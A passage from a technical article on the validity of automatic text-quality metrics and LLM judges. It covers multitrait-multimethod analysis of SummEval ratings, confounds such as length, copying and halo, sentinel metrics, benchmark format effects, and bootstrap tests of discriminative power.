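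| Judge A: fluency | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.90) |

Judge A's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.65 for coherence and 0.60 for fluency. Both correlations are well above those between different qualities scored by different methods (0.25 and 0.28), and also above those between different qualities scored by the same method (0.35 and 0.45). The fourth criterion needs at least three constructs, because two give only one correlation per method, which is not enough to form a pattern.

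| | Experts: coherence | Experts: fluency | Judge B: coherence | Judge B: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: coherence | (0.90) | | | |
| Experts: fluency | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Judge B: coherence | 0.65 | 0.68 | (0.92) | |
| Judge B: fluency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.85 | (0.90) |

Judge B agrees with the experts exactly as well as judge A does, so the two judges would look equally good in a study that reported only those agreements. But judge B's coherence scores correlate more strongly with the experts' fluency ratings (0.68) than with their coherence ratings (0.65). Its two sets of scores also correlate at 0.85, close to the ceiling of 0.91 that their reliabilities allow, so asking judge B about fluency instead of coherence changes little. The experts' ratings of the two qualities correlate at only 0.35, so the overlap in judge B's scores comes from the judge rather than the summaries.

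### The expert ratings in SummEval

Xiao and colleagues applied the matrix to text metrics as part of MetricEval, a framework that also covers reliability and agreement with an accepted criterion. Their case study applied 16 automatic metrics to 1,700 SummEval summaries, written by 17 systems for 100 articles. They first ran each metric twice on the same outputs, and some of the LLM-based metrics fell below the conventional reliability threshold of 0.9. They also found that ROUGE scores were less consistent across articles when the metric counted longer word sequences.

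For construct validity they began with the human ratings. Three experts had each rated four qualities, so treating each expert as a method gives a matrix with 12 rows and 12 columns. The 66 correlations between different sets of ratings, all Kendall's, fall into these ranges:

| Qualities | Same expert | Different experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence with itself | | 0.69–0.81 |
| Consistency with itself | | 0.68–0.79 |
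| Fluency with itself | | 0.40–0.63 |
| Relevance with itself | | 0.72–0.79 |
| Coherence and relevance | 0.65–0.71 | 0.56–0.74 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.41–0.65 | 0.37–0.74 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.21–0.59 | 0.26–0.60 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.44–0.52 | 0.34–0.64 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.30–0.67 | 0.33–0.57 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.09–0.41 | 0.17–0.57 |

By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, fluency does worse than coherence and relevance, the two qualities whose overlap Xiao and colleagues pointed out. For each pair of experts, their agreement on a quality can be compared with the six correlations between one expert's ratings of that quality and the other's ratings of a different one. Three pairs of experts make 18 comparisons per quality. The agreement is higher in all 18 for consistency and relevance, in 17 for coherence, and in only 10 for fluency. For example,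 expert 1's fluency ratings correlate at 0.74 with expert 2's relevance ratings but at 0.53 with expert 2's fluency ratings. If the agreement is instead compared with the correlations between each expert's own ratings of that quality and of the others, only fluency's count changes, to 11.

A lack of variation in the ratings may explain part of this. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the median expert fluency rating was 5, the maximum, for 86% of the summaries in a 16-system version of the dataset. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when a sample varies little on a construct, and that the matrix is especially hard to interpret when this affects some constructs more than others.

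### What G-Eval's scores followed

Xiao and colleagues built a second matrix from three methods: the experts' combined ratings, G-Eval running on GPT-3.5, and G-Eval running on GPT-4. The part that compares the experts with the GPT-4 version is as follows:

| Experts' ratings | G-Eval: coherence | G-Eval: consistency | G-Eval: fluency | G-Eval: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
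| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right should hold the highest value in each row and column. It does for consistency and, narrowly, for relevance, but not for coherence or fluency. The fluency score correlates more strongly with relevance (0.72) and coherence (0.65) than with fluency (0.60).

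G-Eval's coherence and relevance scores correlate at 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the experts' combined ratings. Consistency is the only quality for which G-Eval's score correlates more strongly with the experts' ratings of that quality (0.72) than with any of G-Eval's other scores (at most 0.71). Across the six pairs of qualities, the average correlation is 0.71 for G-Eval and 0.52 for the experts. G-Eval and the experts also differ in which pairs correlate most strongly. Correlating G-Eval's six correlations with the experts' six, as Marsh and colleagues describe, gives only 0.36.

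With GPT-3.5, all four scores correlated most strongly with the experts' fluency ratings, whatever quality the prompt named. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar problems in separate tests of GPT-3.5 on SummEval and identifies a likely cause. The prompts asked the model to write an analysis before giving a score, and some analyses of one quality included remarks about others.

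SummaQA, an older metric, measures how well a question-answering model can fill in blanks about an article using only the summary. It responded to only one of the four qualities, consistency. Xiao and colleagues considered this a strength in a consistency metric, although G-Eval's consistency score agreed slightly better with the experts. Closer agreement matters more when choosing the most factual system, but a metric that responds to one quality is more useful for working out why a system scores badly.

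### Factor analysis and what a good fit shows

Factor analysis tries to account for many correlations with a few unobserved factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states in advance which factor each measure reflects and then checks how well this model reproduces the data. Xiao and colleagues specified four factors, one per quality, and let each of the 12 sets of expert ratings depend only on its own:

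$$X_j = \lambda_j f_k + U_j$$

Here X_j is the score behind rating j, f_k is the factor for quality k, and U_j is everything else that affects the rating, including error. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the rating reflects the factor. Because the ratings had only five levels and clustered near the top, Xiao and colleagues used a version of the model in which thresholds divide a continuous score into the five levels.

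The model implies a correlation for every pair of ratings. When the ratings concern different qualities, this correlation is the product of the two loadings and the correlation between the factors. Expert 1's loadings were 0.90 for coherence and 0.79 for relevance, and those two factors correlated at 0.86, so the implied correlation is 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.86 = 0.61. The software searches for the loadings and factor correlations that bring the implied values closest to the observed ones, and fit indices summarise the remaining differences.

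The model fitted very well, with a Comparative Fit Index of 0.999, where 1 is best, and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.047, where 0 is best and values below 0.05 conventionally count as good. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the experts rated four factors. But a model can fit well even when two of its factors are nearly the same. The coherence and relevance factors correlate at 0.86, so they share 74% of their variance, while the other five correlations between factors range from 0.51 to 0.68. Xiao and colleagues do not report a comparison with a model that merges coherence and relevance into one factor. If that model fitted nearly as well, the data would give little reason to treat the two qualities as separate.

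The model also can't detect a confusion that all three experts share. The experts used the same scale and definitions, so they are much less independent than, for example, a rating and a reading test. If they all let relevance influence their coherence ratings, the resulting correlation would appear in the model as a real link between the two qualities.

A fuller model would add a factor for each method. Marsh and colleagues report that such models often fail to reach a usable solution, even on data simulated to fit them. They instead measure each combination of construct and method with several indicators, estimate correlations free of random error, and apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to those correlations. For an LLM judge, the indicators could be several differently worded coherence prompts. However, Marsh and colleagues demonstrated the approach on 18,047 students, while a system-level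 study of metrics may have fewer than 20 systems.

### Thresholds

One rule of thumb accepts two constructs as distinct if their correlation, corrected for unreliability, is below 0.70. Another puts the limit at 0.85. Suppose the measures of two qualities correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.77. The uncorrected correlation is below both limits, but the corrected one is above 0.70, so the pair fails the first rule and passes the second.

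These limits also assume Pearson's correlation. Expert 2's coherence and relevance ratings have a Kendall correlation of 0.65, which would look acceptable if read as a Pearson correlation. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of τ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of sin(πτ/2), which is 0.85 here. Both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.98, so correcting for unreliability raises this to 0.87, and the pair fails both rules. The correction is even less certain for an LLM judge, because Zhu showed that the reliability coefficient depends partly on which texts the judge scored.

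Claes Fornell and David Larcker proposed a different test in 1981. The square root of a factor's average squared loading should exceed its correlation with any other factor. The experts' relevance loadings of 0.79, 0.85 and 0.64 give 0.77, and their coherence loadings give 0.85. Both are below the 0.86 correlation between the two factors, so coherence and relevance fail. Consistency (0.98) and fluency (0.93) pass, since neither correlates above 0.68 with another factor. Noisy measures have trouble passing this test. If every loading were 0.70, two factors that correlated at 0.72 would fail, even though they shared only about half their variance.

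Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, argue for judging how distinct two constructs are, rather than just whether they are distinct. This approach suits the SummEval expert ratings, in which coherence and relevance are barely distinct and the other pairs are moderately related.

### How much a failed comparison shows

Correlations across only 17 systems are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a Kendall correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.39 to 0.81, and for 0.75 from about 0.55 to 0.87. Chance could therefore easily explain why G-Eval's coherence score correlated more with fluency than with coherence. The correlation of 0.90 between its coherence and relevance scores is firmer evidence, with an interval from about 0.81 to 0.95.

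Small samples also tend to make measures look worse than they are. Each validity correlation has to exceed many others, and in a small sample one of those may be higher by chance. Campbell and Fiske expected this effect even in a study of 124 people.

Another objection is that measures of fluency, coherence and relevance ought to correlate, because a strong summariser usually does well on all three. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay scoring, likewise attributes most of the raw correlation between traits to writers' real ability. The matrix helps here because a real link between two qualities should show up in every method. Only the excess of the judge's 0.90 over the experts' 0.69 counts against G-Eval, and some of that could be due to chance.

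A study with only one method can't make this comparison. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria, which correlated with one another at 0.45 to 0.74. The study infers that the criteria probably reflect two or three underlying factors. The correlations could arise because some agents are better overall, or because of how the attempts were scored. They don't make any criterion redundant, since each one added information to the decision about whether to accept an attempt.

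Low correlations can also be misleading. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), one of six dimensions of reasoning quality had no significant correlation with the other five (all |r| ≤ 0.229). The analysis had only 28 observations, from seven models on four datasets. Even if all 28 were independent, a correlation of 0.229 would be compatible with a true value as high as 0.55. A dimension made of random numbers would also look distinct from the others, which is why Campbell and Fiske put convergent validity first.

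The hardest objection to answer is that human ratings that mix coherence with relevance cannot serve as a clean standard. The matrix is still usable because it treats the experts as one method among several, but when two methods disagree, it may not show which is wrong. For instance, the experts agreed only weakly on fluency, which makes it harder to conclude that G-Eval's coherence score really followed fluency. Xiao and colleagues recommend revisiting the definitions of the qualities, the instructions to raters and the test set, which may not contain systems that are good at one quality and bad at another. If that fails, they suggest dividing up summary quality differently.

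### Judges from 2026

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a multitrait-multimethod matrix to personality rather than text quality. Language models played particular people, and the study measured six traits in three ways. The simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose between options in set scenarios, and wrote free answers that an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by default, scored. Across three datasets, scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more than scores for different traits in 63% to 75% of the tests. This is evidence against a response style that moves all six traits together. However, the same model produced the answers for all three methods, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell how much of the agreement came from the persona and how much from the model's own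 style.

Haldar and colleagues returned to SummEval with two open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as judges. For the crowd workers, the experts and each model, they used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely scores for different qualities agreed. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. The average over the six pairs of qualities was 0.45 for crowd workers, 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. The models therefore seem to separate the qualities about as sharply as the experts do, though they differ in which qualities they separate. Coherence and fluency had an alpha of −0.17 in the experts' ratings but 0.53 in Gemma's, the highest of Gemma's six pairs.

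These figures are weaker evidence of discriminant validity than they look, because alpha falls when one set of scores is generally higher than another, even if both rank the summaries the same way. Gemma's fluency scores had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts' ratings but a Kendall correlation of 0.25, because Gemma usually gave lower marks. The experts gave nearly all summaries high marks for consistency and fluency but not for coherence or relevance. That difference alone would lower alpha between the two pairs of qualities.

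Haldar and colleagues also examined the judges with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Separately on two halves of the data, they selected for each quality the features that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated high, or more often on those rated low. The selections for the same quality overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, and those for different qualities by 62% and 40%. In seven of eight cases, simple models trained to predict the experts' ratings from these features agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. A judge may therefore hold more information about a particular quality than its score reflects. Part of the difference is only a matter of scale, though. For fluency, training a similar model on only the probabilities the judge gave to each score closed most of the gap.

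## Length, format and halo as false sources of agreement

Suppose experts rate longer summaries higher because they cover more of the article, and a metric scores them higher because they contain more words that can match a reference. The scores and ratings will agree even if the metric responds only to length. Length is then a nuisance variable, meaning that it influences the metric's scores and is related to the ratings but is not the construct the metric is meant to measure. The amount of copied text, the scoring format and a rater's general impression can have the same effect. The multitrait-multimethod matrix can reveal that a metric tracks the wrong quality, but it may miss nuisance variables that are not qualities.

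### Holding length constant

A partial correlation estimates how well two measures would agree among outputs of equal length. One way to compute it is to fit a straight line that predicts the metric's scores from length, fit another that predicts the ratings from length, and correlate the two sets of prediction errors. The three ordinary correlations give the same answer:

$$r_{mh\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{m\ell}\,r_{h\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{m\ell}^2)(1-r_{h\ell}^2)}}$$

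where m stands for the metric, h for the human ratings and ℓ for length. Suppose the metric correlates at 0.5 with the ratings, and both correlate at 0.6 with length. Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them, which leaves 0.14 in the numerator. The denominator is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the partial correlation is 0.22. Of the variation in ratings that length doesn't explain, the metric explains about 5%.

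A computer can count words exactly, but many nuisance variables are harder to measure. Suppose the two correlations of 0.6 were with fluency ratings that have a reliability of 0.7. Correcting for this raises each correlation to 0.72, and the partial correlation falls to about −0.03. Controlling for noisy ratings therefore removes too little of the effect of fluency, and the original 0.22 could be entirely due to fluency. The formula also removes only straight-line relationships. If ratings rise with length up to a point and then fall, comparing outputs within narrow bands of length is safer.

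Length may also be part of quality, in which case controlling for it removes real signal. For example, a metric might measure coverage of an article's main points perfectly. If coverage correlates at 0.6 with length, and the ratings correlate at 0.5 with coverage and depend on length only through coverage, then the ratings correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with length. Controlling for length lowers the metric's correlation with the ratings from 0.5 to 0.42, even though the metric has no bias towards length. It's therefore best to report both the raw and partial correlations and to treat a large drop as a reason to investigate.

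Editing the texts can help explain the drop. Padding a summary with repetition makes it longer without adding coverage, so a coverage metric should not score it higher. Whether an edit should affect the score depends on what the metric is meant to measure. As Chen and colleagues point out, a change of register should not change a verdict on overclaiming, but it may change a verdict on tone.

### Metrics that rewarded copying

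In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested metrics that need no reference text. Two of these, FactCC and DAE, use trained models to predict whether an article supports its summary. Across the SummEval summaries, their scores had Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 with human ratings of factual consistency, but 0.59 and 0.76 with density, a measure of the length of copied passages. Density had outperformed most metrics in SummEval's own tests, and here it agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did. If density's correlation with the ratings was also 0.38, DAE's partial correlation with them, controlling for density, was about 0.15.

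Durmus and colleagues call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in the available data but would not in a carefully constructed test set. A metric relies on such a feature if its agreement with people disappears in the test set while its agreement with the feature remains. They approximated this test by looking at systems that copied little but still had consistency ratings above 4.5 out of 5. The table gives the percentage of system pairs that each measure ordered as the human ratings did:

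| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Across all pairs, the two trained metrics did no better than density. Among the faithful systems that copied little, they did worse than chance. These comparisons are harder for any metric because the ratings are close together, but they are the ones developers of good summarisers need to make.

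The metric in the last row was trained adversarially. One part of the network learned to judge consistency and another to predict density, while the training discouraged the part they shared from keeping information useful for predicting density. A version of FactCC built on the same base model but without this step got 27.7% of the harder pairs right. The adversarially trained metric got 59.2%, which is a large improvement but still not far above chance.

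Dialogue metrics had the same problem. On one dataset, USL-H, which combines three aspects of a reply's quality, correlated at 0.50 with human ratings and at 0.51 with the reply's length. FactCC, DAE and USL-H are old, but comparing a metric with a simple feature such as length takes almost no effort and works for any metric.

### Sentinel metrics

A more direct check is to build a metric that lacks the information it needs and see how well it does. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained three such metrics on past human ratings of translations and called them sentinel metrics. One received only the source sentence, one only the reference and one only the translation. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot tell a good translation from a bad one. The translation-only sentinel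 can judge fluency, but not whether the meaning is right.

Perrella and colleagues added the sentinels to the results of the 2023 metrics competition at the Conference on Machine Translation. The translation-only sentinel came tenth in the overall segment-level ranking, with an average score of 0.626, slightly above COMET's 0.622. When the researchers pooled all Chinese-to-English translations into one Pearson correlation, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth, ahead of GEMBA-MQM (a judge based on GPT-4), which ranked seventh, and COMET, which ranked ninth.

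The source-only sentinel probably did well because a metric can raise its pooled correlation by predicting which sentences are hard to translate. When the researchers correlated scores within each source sentence instead, the source-only and reference-only sentinels dropped to the bottom, the translation-only sentinel fell from third to eleventh, and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first.

Unlike partial correlation, grouping by source holds every property of the source constant, including properties nobody has thought to measure. It does not remove nuisance variables in the output, because translations of the same sentence can still differ in length or style.

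Trained metrics may have learned the same shortcuts as the sentinels. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the best metrics in the competition, correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with human ratings (0.650). Similar training data and methods probably explain some of this correlation. But XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although human annotators judged many of these perfect or nearly so.

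The 2024 competition included the three sentinels. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses them to compare meta-metrics, the statistics for ranking metrics, on the principle that a good one should rank the sentinels low. The reference-only sentinel came 25th under three of four meta-metrics and 15th under the other. The translation-only sentinel ranged from 6th to 16th. Fluency can be judged from the translation alone, so some credit is justified, but this sentinel's rank still depended heavily on the choice of meta-metric.

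### Labels that need no reading

A similar check applies to LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch included two rules that did not use the text. On HelpSteer2, a rule that always gave the same label matched 60.0% of the human labels exactly, compared with 39% to 55% for their three main LLM judges. On a set of long answers to questions from Reddit, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the labels, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that.

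The first result reflects a weakness in exact accuracy more than in the judges, because a constant score cannot rank anything and would have no correlation with the labels. The second is more troubling because a judge that recognised ChatGPT's style could agree with these labels without assessing the answers.

Attempts to remove such cues can backfire. The designers of RewardBench, a public set of paired replies, required the preferred replies to be no longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the length bias, so that choosing the shorter reply was correct for 59.7% of the pairs. Lengths are balanced only when the preferred reply is shorter about as often as it is longer.

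LLM judges may no longer have much bias towards length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports verbosity bias below 0.011 across its judges under a single rubric for comparing pairs. However, a dataset's labels may follow length even when a judge doesn't. Chen and colleagues cite a dataset on which a rule based only on length reproduced the labels better than the judge did. Judges with little length bias can also have other biases. Two judges in *Reliability without Validity* had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but a position bias above 0.10, meaning that the order of the replies affected their verdicts.

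### Halo

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences every separate rating. Someone who likes an essay may give it high marks for grammar, argument and vocabulary alike, even if its grammar is poor. The scores then agree more closely than the qualities themselves do.

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo in an August 2026 audit of 12 judges, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. Residual halo is the average correlation between the prediction errors for different competencies. It is positive if a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted.

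The judges' average residual halo was 0.264, with individual values from 0.15 to 0.49. The audit also calculated residual halo for trained human raters on two sets of English school essays. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The plan required a difference of more than 0.10 between the judges' average and the pooled human value, and the difference was 0.116.

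However, the judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. A follow-up had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, with one model for everyone. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges' residual halo | Judges' median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
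| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. The audit still leaves the question unresolved, partly because the follow-up came after the first result was known and might not have happened if that result had been different. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters' halo scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only humans, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges.

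The explanation may be that the model includes so many judges that its estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects their opinion. If a human rater thinks better of an essay than the judges do, the difference appears as a positive error on every trait and looks like halo. The second comparison would then be unfair to the humans. A new pre-registered comparison on the same essays would help, but it would also need a measure of halo that depends less on which other raters are in the model.

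The audit also found that halo fell in five of six cheaper judges when they scored each competency in a separate call, and the median across the six dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls cost more, but they keep a judge's score for one competency out of its context when it scores the next.

### Judges that confuse criteria

Separate prompts may not be enough if a judge reacts to the same faults whatever the prompt asks about. Hu and colleagues tested this with 18 kinds of edit, each designed to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones intact. Human annotators checked a sample, and with detailed definitions their judgements matched the intended effects 94.4% of the time. The table shows the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for four of the edits:

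| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 lowered its fluency scores almost as much for a conflicting fact as for spelling mistakes, although a conflicting fact should not make a sentence less fluent. Changing the order of the sentences barely affected its coherence scores, and deleting a sentence barely affected its informativeness scores. GPT-3.5 therefore reacted to conspicuous faults whichever quality it was scoring, and missed subtler faults even when it was scoring the quality they affected.

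GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Telling the models to use only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently, and more detailed definitions hardly changed the scores. Both models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current judges, but the test is easy to repeat.

Research on chat replies has found similar overlap between criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares replies. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded on one factor, at 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, while safety loaded at only 0.10. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposed two checks for such benchmarks, schematic adherence and psychometric validity. Schematic adherence is how much of the variation in a judge's overall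 verdicts is explained by its scores on the rubric's criteria. Psychometric validity combines evidence on whether scores for one criterion are consistent and whether different criteria can be told apart.

On Arena-Hard Auto, Feuer and colleagues found that the criteria left more than 90% of the variation in the verdicts of one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, unexplained, and that correlations between the factors were above 0.93 for most criteria. The unexplained variation is hard to reconcile with a judge that follows its rubric. The high correlations are harder to interpret without human ratings of the same replies.

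### Benchmarks that agree because of their format

Scoring format can create agreement between whole benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, then correlated the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48. By the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more than a reasoning benchmark does with a knowledge benchmark.

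Except for summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same one. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which individual questions each model would get right, first from a single ability shared by two benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge, less than the 0.016 gain when both tested reasoning.

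By contrast, safety benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias often agreed weakly with others of their own kind, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate. Refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model declines harmful requests, were well separated from over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it answers harmless ones. The two kinds correlated negatively, and treating them as separate abilities improved AUC by 0.062 for these pairs.

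Desai and colleagues measured the effect of format on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format: multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, or free text scored by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they distinguished only between LLM-judged benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the LLM-judged refusal benchmarks.

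The high coefficient for LLM-judged benchmarks does not prove that the judges share a bias, because these benchmarks also require models to write freely, which may draw on different skills from answering multiple-choice questions. Scoring the same answers with several methods would separate the judge's effect from the task's.

In tests of bias, too, agreement between scores depended more on the benchmark's design than on the type of bias it targeted. Gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

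Desai and colleagues then examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a mean absolute correlation 0.15 higher (interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

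### General ability and model size

The main limitation of these findings is that Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability. Some models are better than others at almost everything, so benchmarks for different skills will correlate even if each measures its own skill well. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.85 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.72. BBQ accuracy may therefore correlate with reasoning benchmarks only because stronger models do better on both. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the main pattern of variation shared by all the benchmarks and repeating the analysis on what remains. They also caution that many benchmarks define their concepts vaguely, so a weak correlation may reflect different definitions rather than poor measurement.

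Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for a related variable, the number of parameters in each model. Across 4,395 models, the average Spearman correlation between 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks, was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from model size and correlated the prediction errors. The average fell to 0.48, so model size explains only part of the agreement between tasks. Some of the rest may come from format, since all the tasks were multiple choice.

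A standard factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted such a factor as general ability, but Kearns considers it a proxy for size. The evidence for this is mixed. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the factor. In Kearns's own model, which lets size influence several abilities, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But that model also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for levelling off near the maximum, and rescaling them without any information about size gave almost the same figures (41%, 37% and 14%). The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, though including size did improve the balance between the model's fit and complexity.

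Controlling for size raises the same difficulty as controlling for length. Larger models may reason better, and if they do, removing everything that size predicts also removes some of the ability the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

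## Discriminative power and the number of system pairs a metric separates

A metric cannot help developers choose between two systems if their scores differ by no more than chance would produce. Discriminative power is the share of system pairs whose scores differ by more than that. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, introduced a way to measure it for information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. An earlier approach, the swap method, counted how often two sets of search topics put the same two systems in opposite orders. Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, calls the swap method "somewhat ad hoc" but reports that the two methods generally give consistent results.

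### The procedure

1. List every pair of systems. K systems make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 systems make 105.
2. For one pair, subtract the second system's score from the first's on every item, and average the differences.
3. Subtract that average from each difference. The shifted differences now average zero, as they should if the systems are equally good.
4. Draw from the shifted differences at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, and take its average. Do this 1,000 times or more.
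5. Count how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the original one. Their share is the p-value.
6. Repeat for the other pairs, correct the p-values for the number of pairs, and report the share of pairs that remain significant.

Suppose system A beats system B by 0.02 on average over 100 items, and the per-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. The averages in step 4 then have a standard deviation of about 0.10/√100 = 0.01. The observed difference is two standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.046.

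Subtracting item by item helps because the same items tend to be hard for both systems. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the two sets correlate at 0.78, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the two systems had answered different items, the equivalent figure would be 0.21 and the p-value would rise to 0.35. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) estimated how much losing this pairing increases the variance of the estimated difference between two systems in human ratings of translations. On average, the variance became 2.28 times as large for English to German in 2022, but only 1.16 times for English to Chinese in 2023.

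### Correcting for the number of pairs

If 15 systems were all equally good, testing each pair at the 0.05 level would still produce about five significant differences among the 105 pairs. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both deal with this by setting stricter limits for the p-values. The table applies them to six invented p-values from four systems:

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
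|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | 0.05 × 2/6 = 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.05 × 3/6 = 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 0.05 × 4/6 = 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 0.05 × 5/6 = 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | 0.05 × 6/6 = 0.0500 |

Holm's method goes down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Here that is the third, so two pairs count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value within its limit, here the fourth, and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant, which gives four pairs. Without correction, five pairs would count. The metric's discriminative power on the same data is therefore 33%, 67% or 83%, depending on the correction.

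Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false difference at or below 5%, which suits a claim about a particular pair of systems. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false differences among those declared significant, which is often enough for a summary figure such as discriminative power. But its guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways, which may not be true of comparisons that share a system.

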